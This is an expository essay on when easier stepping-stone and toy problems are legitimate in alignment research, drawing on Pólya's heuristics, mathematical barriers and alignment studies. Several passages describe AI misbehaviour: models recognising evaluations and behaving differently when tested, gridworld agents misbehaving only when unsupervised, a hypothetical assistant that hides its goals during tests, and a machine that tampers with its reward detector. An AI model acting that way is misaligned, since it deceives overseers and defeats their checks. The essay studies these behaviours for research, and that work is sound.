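# When easier stepping-stone and toy problems are legitimate in alignment research

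## Why alignment researchers work on easier problems

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is too capable for them to check its work. Definitions vary somewhat. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that current work tends to emphasise behaviour. Most of the difficulty comes from systems too capable to check, because the usual method of aligning a model depends on checking its work.

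That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, says that the method works very well as long as raters can tell good behaviour from bad. It then describes a hypothetical model, more capable than any human, that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Raters could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted and is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. It is unclear how a model trained on ratings of simpler work would behave in that situation.

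The full problem in alignment research, meaning the problem the field exists to solve, is how to align AI systems more capable than today's. Nobody can run experiments on those systems yet.

### Why the full problem resists direct study

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky wishes AI safety were more like car safety. Engineers can crash test cars and get a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real crash. If they miss a fault, the worst case tends to be a handful of accidents and a recall. Alignment researchers lack most of these advantages.

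The first reason is that the systems researchers ultimately want to align do not exist yet. As Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) write in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, "we do not yet have systems that broadly exceed our abilities". Karnofsky compares the position to studying human medicine with only lab mice. Part of his complaint is now out of date. When he wrote, few AI systems seemed able to deceive their supervisors at all, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes growing experimental evidence of deceptive capabilities, so researchers can now observe some behaviours that they once had to imagine. The same report still finds too little evidence to determine reliably whether and how the capabilities and tendencies of today's models would scale up into a loss of human control.

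Even with such a system in the laboratory, an experimenter would have trouble scoring the experiment. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes this problem in scalable oversight, which covers supervision methods meant to keep working once models reach and pass human-level performance. Verifying such a method requires comparing its verdicts with correct ones, but scalable oversight is by definition needed for tasks on which humans struggle to supply the correct verdict.

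Another weakness of testing is that a model may detect that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models could distinguish transcripts of safety and capability tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Its measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. The researchers used carefully chosen questions to elicit this ability, so the results don't show whether models use it unprompted, or to what effect.

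The evidence on this is untidy. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' results on a test of whether models respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six behaved worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, contrary to the usual fear that models behave better under observation. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, but the guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test cases to real ones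 only approximately and studied only six models.

Evidence on how much it matters that models recognise tests is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are in a test, it has little effect on their behaviour. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers currently believe. A test score may therefore be too high or too low as a guide to real use, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to tell which.

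In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith calls the most fundamental problem "generalization without room for mistakes". A safe AI has to turn down a chance to do something catastrophic, but nobody can safely give it a real chance to see whether it would. Disguising the test better would not solve this problem. Karnofsky compares it to King Lear's, who judged his daughters by how they spoke to him while he still held the throne.

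### The easier problems in use

Researchers therefore work on substitutes. Many of these are toy settings, which are systems or environments simplified so that a question can be studied with few resources. In a grid world, for example, a software agent moves one square at a time around a simulated board and collects points. Researchers also study small neural networks in place of large ones, since a modest laboratory can train many of them and examine each one closely. Some teams deliberately train AI models to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. Theorists prove results about idealized agents with unlimited computing power. Other researchers use benchmark tasks, which are standard tests with a score. One popular set tracks which software jobs a model can finish, from jobs that take a human professional seconds to ones that take hours.

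*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple grid world to study agents that behave well only under supervision, as some diesel cars did when they detected an emissions test. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. A shortcut to the goal crosses a square where the agent is punished, but only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. The researchers wanted the agent to take the longer route in every episode, so they also scored it on a second measure, which the agent never saw. Two then-recent learning algorithms both learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

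That board has the bare structure of the problem and little else that could explain the result, though nothing on it plans or reasons about its trainers. Leike and colleagues argued that an algorithm which fails in such a simple world is also unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one.

Other substitutes keep a large, current model and simplify the situation around it. In sandwiching, the design Bowman and colleagues used, researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the work only at the end. The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman model, except that here experts know the answers. In a first trial on two sets of multiple-choice questions, people who could chat with the model beat the model alone by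 about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. Those results came from only four participants on each set.

### Stepping stones and endpoints

A stepping-stone problem is an easier problem that researchers study because they expect its solution to help with the full problem. If they instead treat solving the easier problem as the achievement and don't continue toward the full problem, it is an endpoint. The two can look identical for a while.

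Suppose a team trains a simulated robot to carry crates across a small grid. A camera is on for half the runs, and the robot has learned to cut across a wet floor whenever the camera is off. The team hides the camera signal from the robot, which can no longer tell the runs apart and takes the dry route every time. The team would be treating the grid as an endpoint if it then published the method as a cure for two-faced behaviour, tuned it until it scored 99 per cent on the grid, and invited others to beat the score.

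Or the team might write down why the method worked. The robot got its information about the camera from a single number, and the team knew where to find it. A language model could pick up the same information from hundreds of small cues that nobody has listed. So the team's next experiment gives a language model some office work, leaves the cues in place, and checks whether any version of the method still works. The code and the first result are the same in both stories, but here the grid was a stepping stone, and it would have been one even if the second experiment had failed.

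Published papers often show which course their researchers intended. Bowman and colleagues simplified the original sandwiching proposal in two ways. Their participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and the answer key of an existing dataset replaced the experts. They said that both simplifications narrowed the conclusions they could draw, and that they expected to undo the changes as it became clearer which techniques showed promise. Leike and colleagues wrote that an agent which "overfits" to their boards, for instance by being trained on the hidden score, would not count as progress. They wanted solutions that generalise, and named more complex and realistic environments as the next step.

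Other researchers can take that step years later. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses five of the 2017 boards and pairs them with five written scenarios that pose the same hazards in realistic work, including a database migration and a compliance review. The step is small, since the researchers wrote the scenarios and so could know the safe choice in each, but it does extend the work beyond the boards.

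### The dispute

Defenders of easier problems argue that science always simplifies. New drugs are tested in glassware, then in animals, then in people, and each stage predicts the next reasonably well. They add that alignment researchers have little else to work on. The forum post *I support the "focus on downstream tasks" pivot* argues that for anyone worried about future AI systems, all tasks are proxy tasks. If so, a researcher who studies a commercial chatbot has no automatic advantage over one who studies an artificial case, and the useful question is which proxies are better.

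A stronger version of the defence is that weak systems already contain the real problem. *Is there a benefit in low capability AI Alignment research?*, another forum post, argues that whenever an AI does something unwanted, the cause is a mismatch between the goal it learned and the goal its makers meant. Higher capability gives the mismatch more ways to appear but does not create it. On this view, small systems are more practical to work on because they use less computing power, allow more complicated experiments, and let researchers test ideas on something real. The argument assumes that matching the two goals stays about as difficult as capability grows, which the post offers as a plausible guess. One reply pointed out that plenty of people already work on aligning current models, and denied that such work is all that alignment needs.

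Critics answer that simplification often removes what makes alignment hard. A comment under *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a post in favour of practical work on current models, argues that the big problem is that humans can't reliably evaluate outcomes. The commenter thinks the likely failure is a system that looks good to its supervisors without being good. That objection applies to any experiment with an answer key, including sandwiching, because someone involved can always find out the truth. *I support the "focus on downstream tasks" pivot* lists further features that today's problems mostly lack: future systems will be very expensive to evaluate, aware of their own situation, and possibly scheming against the people who test them. It concludes that constructing an artificial problem with those features is often better than waiting for a natural one.

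*Structural proxies*, an essay on the same difficulty, takes nearly the opposite position. It recommends looking for problems that arise naturally in current models and come from the same underlying process as the future problem. It warns that much safety work "bounces off the hard parts", and that a simplified problem may have lost the features that make the original solvable as well as those that make it difficult. The essay acknowledges that its approach would miss any challenge that appears only in more powerful systems.

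Burns and colleagues tried to satisfy both camps by experimenting on the core challenge with current models. They wrote that most earlier alignment research either faced that challenge but stayed with theory and toy problems, or experimented on current models and left the challenge out. In their experiment, a weak model stood in for the human supervisor. They trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on answers from a model at about the level of the much weaker GPT-2, and compared the result with a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. On language tasks, the simplest version of this training typically closed about half the gap between the weak supervisor and the GPT-4 trained on correct answers. Adding a term that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to real alignment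 practice.

The paper also lists ways in which the analogy fails. For example, GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human-level text before the experiment, so its abilities may have been unusually easy to draw out. A superhuman model will have no superhuman text to train on. Both defenders and critics can therefore cite the paper, either for the progress it measured or for the problems it lists.

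Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers left out the hard part, and the answer may differ from one experiment to the next. Three criteria might distinguish the legitimate cases. The easier problem would have to keep the central difficulty, the feature of the full problem that makes known methods fail. Researchers would have to state a bridge, an account of how they would carry a solution over to the full problem and what they would lose in doing so. They would also have to set exit conditions, results or dates fixed in advance at which they would stop work on the easier problem or change its direction.

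## Pólya's auxiliary problems and the four ways a problem can be easier

Mathematicians have long worked on easier problems in place of hard ones. The best-known account of how they do it is Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945), a book for students and their teachers. It includes a short dictionary of problem-solving methods, with an entry on the auxiliary problem, which Pólya defines as a problem we consider "not for its own sake" but because we hope it will help us solve another one, the original problem. This is a stepping-stone problem, and Pólya uses the phrase "stepping stone" himself.

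An auxiliary problem can help through its result or its method. To solve x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0, Pólya writes y for x², which gives the quadratic equation y² − 13y + 36 = 0. Its solutions are 4 and 9, so x must be 2, −2, 3 or −3. Here the solver uses the result. Someone who wants the diagonal of a box might instead first find the diagonal of a rectangle and learn to look for a right-angled triangle, a method that also works for the box.

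Pólya also warns that an auxiliary problem takes time away from the original one, and that this time may be lost if the attempt fails. He therefore asks for judgement in choosing one, but he is quite lenient about the reasons. The new problem may look more accessible or more instructive, it may have some aesthetic appeal, or the solver may simply be tired of the old one, though that last reason is easier to justify for a student than for a research field.

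He then sorts auxiliary problems by how much solving them would achieve. Two problems are equivalent if solving either one also solves the other, as with the two equations above. One problem is more ambitious than another if fully solving it would also fully solve the other, but not the reverse. The box is more ambitious than the rectangle, since setting the box's height to zero turns its formula into the rectangle's. Pólya considers moving to a more or less ambitious problem riskier than moving to an equivalent one. Narrowing the original condition loses solutions, and widening it lets in false ones. He warns that after moves in both directions, the solver may lose track of the original problem completely.

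More ambitious problems can nevertheless be the better choice, which Pólya calls the inventor's paradox. He notices that the first four cubes add up to a square, 1 + 8 + 27 + 64 = 100, and that other runs of cubes starting from 1 do too. It is hard to prove directly that the sum is always a square. The stronger claim that the first n cubes always add up to the square of 1 + 2 + … + n is easier to prove because it specifies the square, so one can check that going from n to n + 1 raises that square by exactly (n + 1)³, the next cube. Pólya adds that a more ambitious plan needs some vision behind it, not mere pretension.

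Popular versions of Pólya's advice differ by one word. A course summary of the second edition of *How to Solve It* (1957) recommends finding "an easier problem you can solve". The mathematician John Conway, in his foreword to a later edition, quotes the advice as finding an easier problem you *can't* solve. A reader who follows Conway's version looks for the simplest problem they still can't solve, which is a stricter rule than accepting any easier problem they can.

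### A square inside a triangle

One of Pólya's classroom problems is to draw a square inside a given triangle, with two corners on the base and one on each of the other two sides. For example, the triangle might have a base 12 units long and a top corner 6 units above the point on the base that is 3 units from the left end. The square is hard to place because all four corners have to fit at once.

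Pólya's teacher tells the student to keep part of the condition and drop the rest. Suppose the student stops requiring the square's top right corner to touch the triangle's right-hand side. The left-hand side rises 2 units for every unit across, so the student can start 1 unit along the base, go up 2 units to reach the left-hand side, and draw a square with sides of 2 units. Its top right corner is 3 across and 2 up, well inside the triangle. Starting half a unit along gives a smaller square, with its top right corner 1.5 across and 1 up.

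Neither square is the answer, so the teacher asks how the free corner can vary. The two corners found so far lie on a straight line from the left end of the base, rising 2 units for every 3 across. Pólya stops at the student's guess that the free corner always lies on a straight line, but the proof is short. If we enlarge one of the squares from the left end of the base, its bottom edge stays on the base, its top left corner stays on the left-hand side, and its top right corner moves directly away from that point. Every square that meets the reduced condition is an enlargement or reduction of this one from the same point, so all the free corners lie on the same line.

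The student can now restore the missing condition. The free corner must also lie on the right-hand side of the triangle, which falls 2 units for every 3 across. The line meets that side at 6 across and 4 up, so the square has sides of 4 and stands on the base between 2 and 6.

A student who stopped at the first small square would have solved the easier problem but learned almost nothing about the original. The answer came from describing *all* the solutions of the easier problem and then finding the one that met the dropped condition.

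### Whether people can learn to do this

Pólya's examples don't show that his advice helps people solve problems they wouldn't have solved anyway. In *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance*, Schoenfeld (1979) tested this with seven science and mathematics students at Berkeley. Each took a five-problem test, worked through 20 practice problems over two weeks, and took a second five-problem test. All seven spent the same time on the same practice problems and saw the same solutions. Four, chosen at random, also received a list of five strategies, with notes showing where each solution used one. Two of the strategies, trying a similar problem with fewer variables and setting subgoals, were close to Pólya's auxiliary problems.

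Together, the four trained students completely solved 4 of the 20 problems they attempted on the first test and 13 on the second. The three untrained students solved 5 out of 15 both times. Each trained student improved more than any untrained one, which would happen by chance one time in 35.

One problem on the second test was to prove that (p² + 1)(q² + 1)(r² + 1)(s² + 1)/(pqrs) is at least 16 for positive p, q, r and s. The quick way is to prove that (p² + 1)/p is at least 2 and multiply the four such inequalities. Three of the four trained students solved the problem. None of the others did, though one had worked out the strategy from the practice problems and came close.

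The experiment was tiny. Besides getting a list of strategies, the trained students practised one strategy at a time, while the others saw the problems in mixed order. During the second test, the trained students also got a reminder every five minutes to look at the list again. One of them was doing pointless algebra until the reminder came, then chose the right strategy and solved the problem. Schoenfeld concluded that students who know how to use a strategy will not necessarily use it. He also cites an earlier study in which training in such strategies seemed to help students write proofs, and another in which general strategies transferred to new problems less well than hoped.

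Training in subgoals showed no clear benefit. Schoenfeld blamed his own instruction and explained that "subgoals" is only a convenient label for a class of different skills. Pólya's "specialization" looks like another such label. In his examples it can mean trying small numbers to find a pattern, choosing an extreme case to refute a claim, setting a length to zero to check a formula, or solving a simple case in order to build on it. Someone told only to specialize would still have to work out which of these to do.

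"Find an easier problem" can mean finding a relaxation of the original problem, a special case of it, a component of it, or an analogue of it. Success or failure means something different in each case.

### Relaxations

A relaxation is an easier problem made by dropping constraints, so every solution of the original problem also solves it. Forgetting about the square's fourth corner was a relaxation, and the correct square, with sides of 4, is one of the many squares it allows. If a relaxation has no solution, neither does the original. But a solution to the relaxation may not solve the original, as the square with sides of 2 shows.

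In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2020) uses relaxation to look for the hard parts of alignment. Computing power and data are both growing fast, so he assumes both are unlimited and asks what would still be difficult. He compares this to planning a drive across the United States. Petrol stations are everywhere, so a driver can ignore them until the route is settled, but the driver of an electric car has to consider charging stations from the start. With unlimited computing power, a system could predict as well as its data allowed, for example by using Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that weighs every explanation a computer program could express. Any problem that such a predictor would still have is probably one of the hard parts.

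In a comment under the post, Wentworth gives the rule that a relaxed problem "cannot ever be any harder than the original". He adds that if it seems harder, someone has made a mistake.

Wentworth's rule is consistent with the inventor's paradox, in which the stronger claim about cubes was easier to prove. The rule concerns which solutions exist, and any proof of the stronger claim also proves the weaker one, so the weaker claim cannot require more. People may still find a relaxed problem harder to work on, because someone who looks only at the weaker claim may never think of the proof. For the same reason, a long and fruitless search is weaker evidence than a proof of impossibility. Wentworth allows for this by calling a problem a good *candidate* for a hard problem when nobody knows how to solve it even with unlimited data and computing power.

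John Maxwell, replying to the post, objected that some failures might appear only when data and computing power are unlimited. His example was a feared flaw in Solomonoff induction, that some of the explanations it weighs could contain agents trying to manipulate its predictions. He was unsure whether every method would develop this flaw as it grew or only this idealized one. Wentworth agreed that the failure of one method does not show that a problem is hard. Designers in the relaxed setting may use unlimited computing power, but they don't have to. If they can avoid the flaw by not using Solomonoff induction, the problem is still easy in the relaxed setting. An impossibility result there applies to the original problem only if it covers every method, including those that use limited computing power.

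Another commenter, Donald Hobson, focused on successes. He argued that a method which needs infinite computing power is often easier to find, and is a good place to start looking for finite approximations. That may well be true, but it is a hope about where to search, since checking every possible answer solves many problems on paper that no real computer could finish.

### Special cases

A special case asks the original question about only some of its instances. A method that works for every triangle must work for isosceles triangles, so if no method works for those, no method works for all triangles. Here too, if the special case is impossible, so is the original problem, but solving the special case doesn't necessarily solve the original.

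Pólya illustrates this with the claim that, in any triangle, the radius of the inscribed circle, which touches all three sides, plus the radius of the circle through the three corners never exceeds the longest altitude. The claim holds for an equilateral triangle, where the sum equals the altitude, and for a very tall and thin one. It fails for a very flat one. In an isosceles triangle with base 10 and height 1, the radii add up to about 13.5, while the longest altitude is just under 2.

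One failure disproved the rule, even though it had passed two earlier tests. Pólya recommends testing extreme cases because people who invent general rules tend to overlook them. For example, someone with a rule about all mammals should test it on whales. A rule that survives a test it was likely to fail deserves more confidence, though it remains unproven.

A solved special case can also lead to the full solution if someone finds the missing step. Another of Pólya's examples asks how close two ships come when they sail in straight lines at constant speeds. He first supposes that one ship is at anchor, so the shortest distance is the perpendicular from that ship to the other's course. Few of the possible cases have a ship at anchor, but they can all be reduced to this one because motion is relative. Subtracting one ship's velocity from both brings that ship to a standstill without changing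 the distance between them at any moment. In terms of the three criteria, the remark about relative motion is the bridge. David Hilbert had gone further in his 1900 lecture on open problems, rating specialization as more important than generalization.

Whether an alignment experiment is a special case depends on how the full problem is worded. If the claim is that a learning algorithm behaves safely in every environment, the agents that misbehaved in the grid worlds of Leike and colleagues refute it, because grid worlds are environments. But if the problem is to align systems more capable than today's, a simple agent in a grid world is not an instance of it. The agent's failure may still be informative, but it doesn't prove anything about those more capable systems.

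### Components

A component is one part of a larger problem. Constructing a circle, for instance, requires finding its centre and radius, and one may be easier to find than the other. Pólya advises splitting a problem only as far as necessary. He calls it a foolish habit to start on the details before understanding the whole problem.

Failure on a component usually rules out only the plans that need it. Pólya's example is the lemma, or auxiliary theorem. A mathematician who wants to prove theorem A may notice that A would follow from another claim B, and set out to prove B. If B is false, that approach fails, but A may have another proof.

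Suppose, similarly, that a laboratory plans to keep its AI systems safe by reading their intentions from their internal computations. A proof that nobody can do this reliably would rule out that plan, but not a rival plan that restricts what the systems can do. But when every possible solution must include a particular part, that part is also a relaxation, and proving it impossible proves the whole problem impossible.

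Solving every part may not be enough either, because the solutions have to fit together. Pólya constructs a triangle from its base, its height and the angle at the top. The height puts the top corner on a line parallel to the base, and the angle puts it on an arc above the base, so the corner must be where the line and the arc meet. Each requirement is easy to satisfy by itself, but the line and the arc don't always meet. If the base is 2 units long and the top angle is a right angle, the arc is a semicircle with a radius of 1, so no such triangle can be 2 units high.

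### Analogues

An analogue is a different system that researchers study because they think it resembles the one they care about. Neither a success nor a failure on the analogue logically implies anything about the original system.

Analogy can still be persuasive. A uniform rod balances at its midpoint, which divides it 1 to 1. A triangle balances at a point that divides the line from a corner to the middle of the opposite side 2 to 1. Pólya invites the reader to guess 3 to 1 for a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces. The guess is right, but it needs its own proof.

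Pólya illustrates the value of such evidence with Columbus's crew, who knew that sailors near land often see birds. Seeing birds made it more credible that land was near, though they had seen birds before without finding land. He contrasts this with strict logic, where if A guarantees B and B is false, then A is certainly false. If B is true, A only becomes more credible, and reasonable people can disagree about how much. With an analogue, we are also guessing that A guarantees B. A method that fails on a small model may still work on a large one, because the failure may have been caused by something specific to the small model.

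An analogy can also be exact. Two systems are isomorphic if some one-to-one pairing of their objects preserves the relations of interest. Every result about those relations then carries over from one system to the other, but only after someone has shown that such a pairing exists.

An easier problem can relate to the original in several of these ways at once. Pólya's rectangle is a two-dimensional analogue of the box and also the special case of a box with no height. It can also be a component of the box problem. If the sides of the box are a, b and c, the diagonal of one face is √(a² + b²). That diagonal and the side c form a right-angled triangle whose longest side is the diagonal of the box, √(a² + b² + c²). Pólya calls the rectangle a "rather lucky" choice because both the method and the result of solving the rectangle problem are useful.

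Experiments that stand in for people supervising superhuman AI are rarely special cases or relaxations of that problem. The experiment by Burns and colleagues, in which a weak model supervises GPT-4, is neither. How much we can learn from it depends on whether it shares the difficulty that matters with the original problem, and researchers have to argue that from the details of both.

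## Whether the easier problem keeps the central difficulty

An easier problem keeps the central difficulty if the known methods that fail on the original also fail on it for the same reason. Conway's advice to look for an easier problem you can't solve doesn't require the reason to be the same. An easier problem may be unsolved because of some complication of its own, and someone who solves it may learn nothing about what makes the original hard.

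If an easier problem keeps the central difficulty, solving it requires something that the known methods lack. Otherwise, a known method may be enough, and success is little evidence of progress on the original problem.

### 3-SAT, planar 3-SAT and 2-SAT

Computer science has unusually clear examples. The 3-SAT problem starts with variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A clause has at most three entries and holds if at least one of them is true. The task is to choose values that make every clause hold, or to show that no choice does. Trying every combination is impractical with many variables, since 100 variables have about 10³⁰ combinations. Nobody has found a method that is fast on every list, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for a large class of other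 problems, for many of which decades of work have found no fast method.

2-SAT restricts 3-SAT by allowing at most two entries per clause. Planar 3-SAT instead restricts how variables and clauses connect. If each variable and each clause is a dot, and a line joins each clause to each of its variables, planar 3-SAT allows only lists that can be drawn without any lines crossing.

Planar 3-SAT is still NP-complete despite the ban on crossings. Wherever two lines cross, we can insert a few variables and clauses that carry both values across unchanged. This turns any list of clauses into a planar one of manageable length, so a fast method for planar lists would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

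2-SAT is easy. If the clauses are "a or b", "not a or c" and "not c or d", making a true forces c to be true, which in turn forces d to be true. If these forced steps had led to a contradiction, we would have started again with a false. Since they didn't, every clause containing a variable we have set is satisfied and the others are unaffected, so we never need to reconsider a. A well-organised method based on such steps takes time proportional to the number of clauses. In 3-SAT, each clause has three entries, so ruling out one can leave a choice between the other two. We then have to guess again, and a wrong guess may only show up many guesses later.

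Short clauses don't always remove the difficulty, since finding values that satisfy *as many* two-entry clauses as possible is as hard as 3-SAT. Work on 2-SAT also has some use for 3-SAT, because programs that solve practical 3-SAT problems use the same forced steps between guesses. But solving 2-SAT would give no reason to think that a fast method for 3-SAT was close.

### The Poincaré conjecture

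It can be much harder to see in advance which version of a problem keeps the difficulty. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether a finite three-dimensional space with no edge must be a three-dimensional sphere, apart from stretching and bending, if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Mathematicians later asked a matching question in every dimension. The higher dimensions were solved first, although mathematicians stuck on dimensions three and four had assumed they would be harder still. Stephen Smale published a proof for all dimensions from five up in 1961, Michael Freedman settled dimension four in 1982, and Grigori Perelman settled dimension three in 2002 and 2003.

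High dimensions are easier because they have more room. Smale's proof has to remove unwanted crossings between parts of a space by sliding one part across a disc until it is clear of the other. This can fail if the disc crosses itself. Two lines on a sheet of paper may be unable to avoid each other, but in a room we can lift one over the other. In general, a slight nudge separates two objects if their dimensions add up to less than the dimension of the space around them. A disc is two-dimensional, so the dimensions of any two pieces of it add up to 4, and five dimensions are enough to separate them. In four dimensions some crossing points may remain, and in three the disc can cross itself along whole curves.

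Smale solved infinitely many cases with a manoeuvre that was impossible in the original case, dimension three. For that case, Perelman needed a quite different method, which gradually evens out the curvature of a space. Smale's theorem was a major achievement, but the number of dimensions solved was a poor measure of progress on dimension three. Mathematicians could see what the higher-dimensional cases had left out only after Smale had used the extra room those dimensions provide.

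### The parity barrier

Mathematicians sometimes understand a difficulty well enough to give a barrier, which is an argument or theorem showing that a whole class of methods cannot overcome it. One of the best-known barriers concerns the twin prime conjecture, which is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13.

In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70,000,000 apart. Polymath, a large online collaboration, reduced the distance to 4,680, and James Maynard reduced it to 600. In *Variants of the Selberg sieve, and bounded intervals containing many primes*, Polymath (2014) reduced it to 246, and to 6 if they assumed an unproved conjecture about how evenly primes and related sequences are spread. They also argue that methods of this kind can never get below 6, so the rapid progress doesn't mean that 2 will come soon.

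The methods, called sieves, start with a set of numbers and remove multiples of 2, 3, 5 and so on, in the hope that primes are left. Mathematicians estimate how many numbers survive by counting how many members of the set are divisible by each number up to some limit. Atle Selberg found a set for which these counts look ordinary although it contains no primes. *Toward a theory of prime producing sieves* (Ford, 2023) describes it as the set of numbers with an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 6 = 2 × 3 belongs to it and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 does not. A prime has only one prime factor, so no prime belongs.

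Selberg's set consists of the numbers with an even number of prime factors, which make up about half of all numbers. Multiplying a number by 3 adds one prime factor, so the result is in the set exactly when the original number is not, which is again about half the time. About a third of the set's members are therefore multiples of 3, the same share as among all numbers. The same reasoning works for other divisors. A sieve thus gets essentially the same counts from Selberg's set as from the remaining numbers, which include every prime, so no argument from these counts alone can prove that a set contains a prime. Such an argument also can't give an accurate upper limit on the number of primes. The remaining numbers contain twice the usual share of primes, so any limit that allows for them must be at least double the true number for an ordinary set, as Maynard (2022) notes in *Counting primes*.

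Polymath extend the argument to pairs. Both members of a twin prime pair have an odd number of prime factors, so they have the same parity. Suppose we keep only the numbers n for which n and n + 2 have different parities. This discards every twin pair. If parities behave like coin tosses, as number theorists believe, it also leaves the proportions that a sieve relies on unchanged. A sieve proof that twin primes exist would then also prove that they exist among the remaining numbers, which include no twin primes.

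We can rule out a distance of 4 in a similar way by looking at n, n + 2 and n + 6 together. If we keep only the cases where n + 2 differs in parity from both of the others, we lose all the prime pairs in these triples that are 2 or 4 apart. But n and n + 6 then have the same parity, so they may both be prime. We can't exclude all three pairs at once, because there are only two parities and two of the three numbers must share one. This is why sieves can reach a distance of 6. The proof shows that for infinitely many n, at least two of the three numbers are prime, but it doesn't show which two.

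Polymath call their argument informal and heuristic, since nobody has proved that parities behave like coin tosses. The argument also applies only to methods that use this kind of information. Maynard describes an alternative, "bilinear" estimates, which count products of two fairly large numbers and allow any choice of weights for each factor. In Selberg's set, the parity of one factor determines the parity of the other, so suitable weights reveal the pattern. John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec used bilinear information to prove that infinitely many primes have the form a² + b⁴. Polymath knew of no plausible way to get such information for twin primes.

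A barrier limits what steady progress shows about reaching the final goal. The reduction from 600 to 246 was a real theorem, but it gave no reason to think that a proof for 2 was near. The barrier also helps readers judge new proposals. Any valid proof of the twin prime conjecture must use some fact that distinguishes numbers with an even number of prime factors from those with an odd number, and readers can look for that fact before they check the details.

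### Obstructions in alignment research

The alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen cites an interview in which Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians in Polymath, talks about obstructions in mathematical research. Benson-Tilsen believes that alignment is "in shambles" partly because researchers have not absorbed this idea, and that many of them work on things that people already more or less know cannot address the hard problems.

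An alignment counterpart to Selberg's set might be a pair of AI systems that a method cannot tell apart. Suppose one assistant has the goals its developers intended, and another has different goals but behaves identically to the first whenever it recognises a test. A method that uses only behaviour in recognisable tests gets the same data from both, however much researchers refine it. Better scores, like smaller gaps between primes, would then be progress that leaves the central difficulty in place. A method that also examined the systems' internal computations might avoid this limitation, much as bilinear estimates avoid the parity barrier.

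The analogy is weaker than it looks because Selberg's set certainly exists, while whether training would produce the deceptive assistant, and how often, is an empirical question. A training method that hardly ever produced such an assistant might be good enough even if no test could detect one. Most obstructions in alignment are informal arguments like this one, and researchers disagree about how much they rule out. Benson-Tilsen's complaint is fairest when a researcher believes that the full problem includes deception but runs an experiment in which no system could deceive anyone.

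### What would still be hard with unlimited computing power

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) built a research programme around this criterion, but later ended the programme. *MIRI's Approach* (Soares, 2015) explains that MIRI's researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". From the answers, they chose problems that they could make mathematical progress on immediately, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely leave to an AI system.

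One way to simplify the challenge is to assume unlimited computing power, an approach called unbounded analysis, which Wentworth also used later. Soares asks how we would program a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet and robotic factories, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. "Diamond" means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and in this exercise it doesn't matter what the machine takes apart to get the carbon. The exercise therefore removes both the limits on computing and the problem of describing human values.

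We do know how to write a program for a related task. Suppose an indestructible box displays a score, and the goal is to maximize that score. The machine can use a version of Solomonoff induction, in which every computer program up to some length is a hypothesis about the box and simpler ones count for more. It then uses the hypotheses that fit its observations to choose the actions with the highest predicted score. The machine doesn't need to analyze how a hypothesis works, because each one outputs a predicted score.

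To measure diamond, the machine would have to look inside each hypothesis, find the carbon atoms and count their bonds, because there is no score to read. Nobody knows how to find carbon atoms when a hypothesis can be any computer program. Even if someone labelled them in one model of the world, the machine might later adopt a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, and the label would have to carry over. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls this the ontology identification problem. Rewarding the machine for the readings of a diamond detector would avoid the problem, but a sufficiently capable machine could get the highest readings by tampering with the detector.

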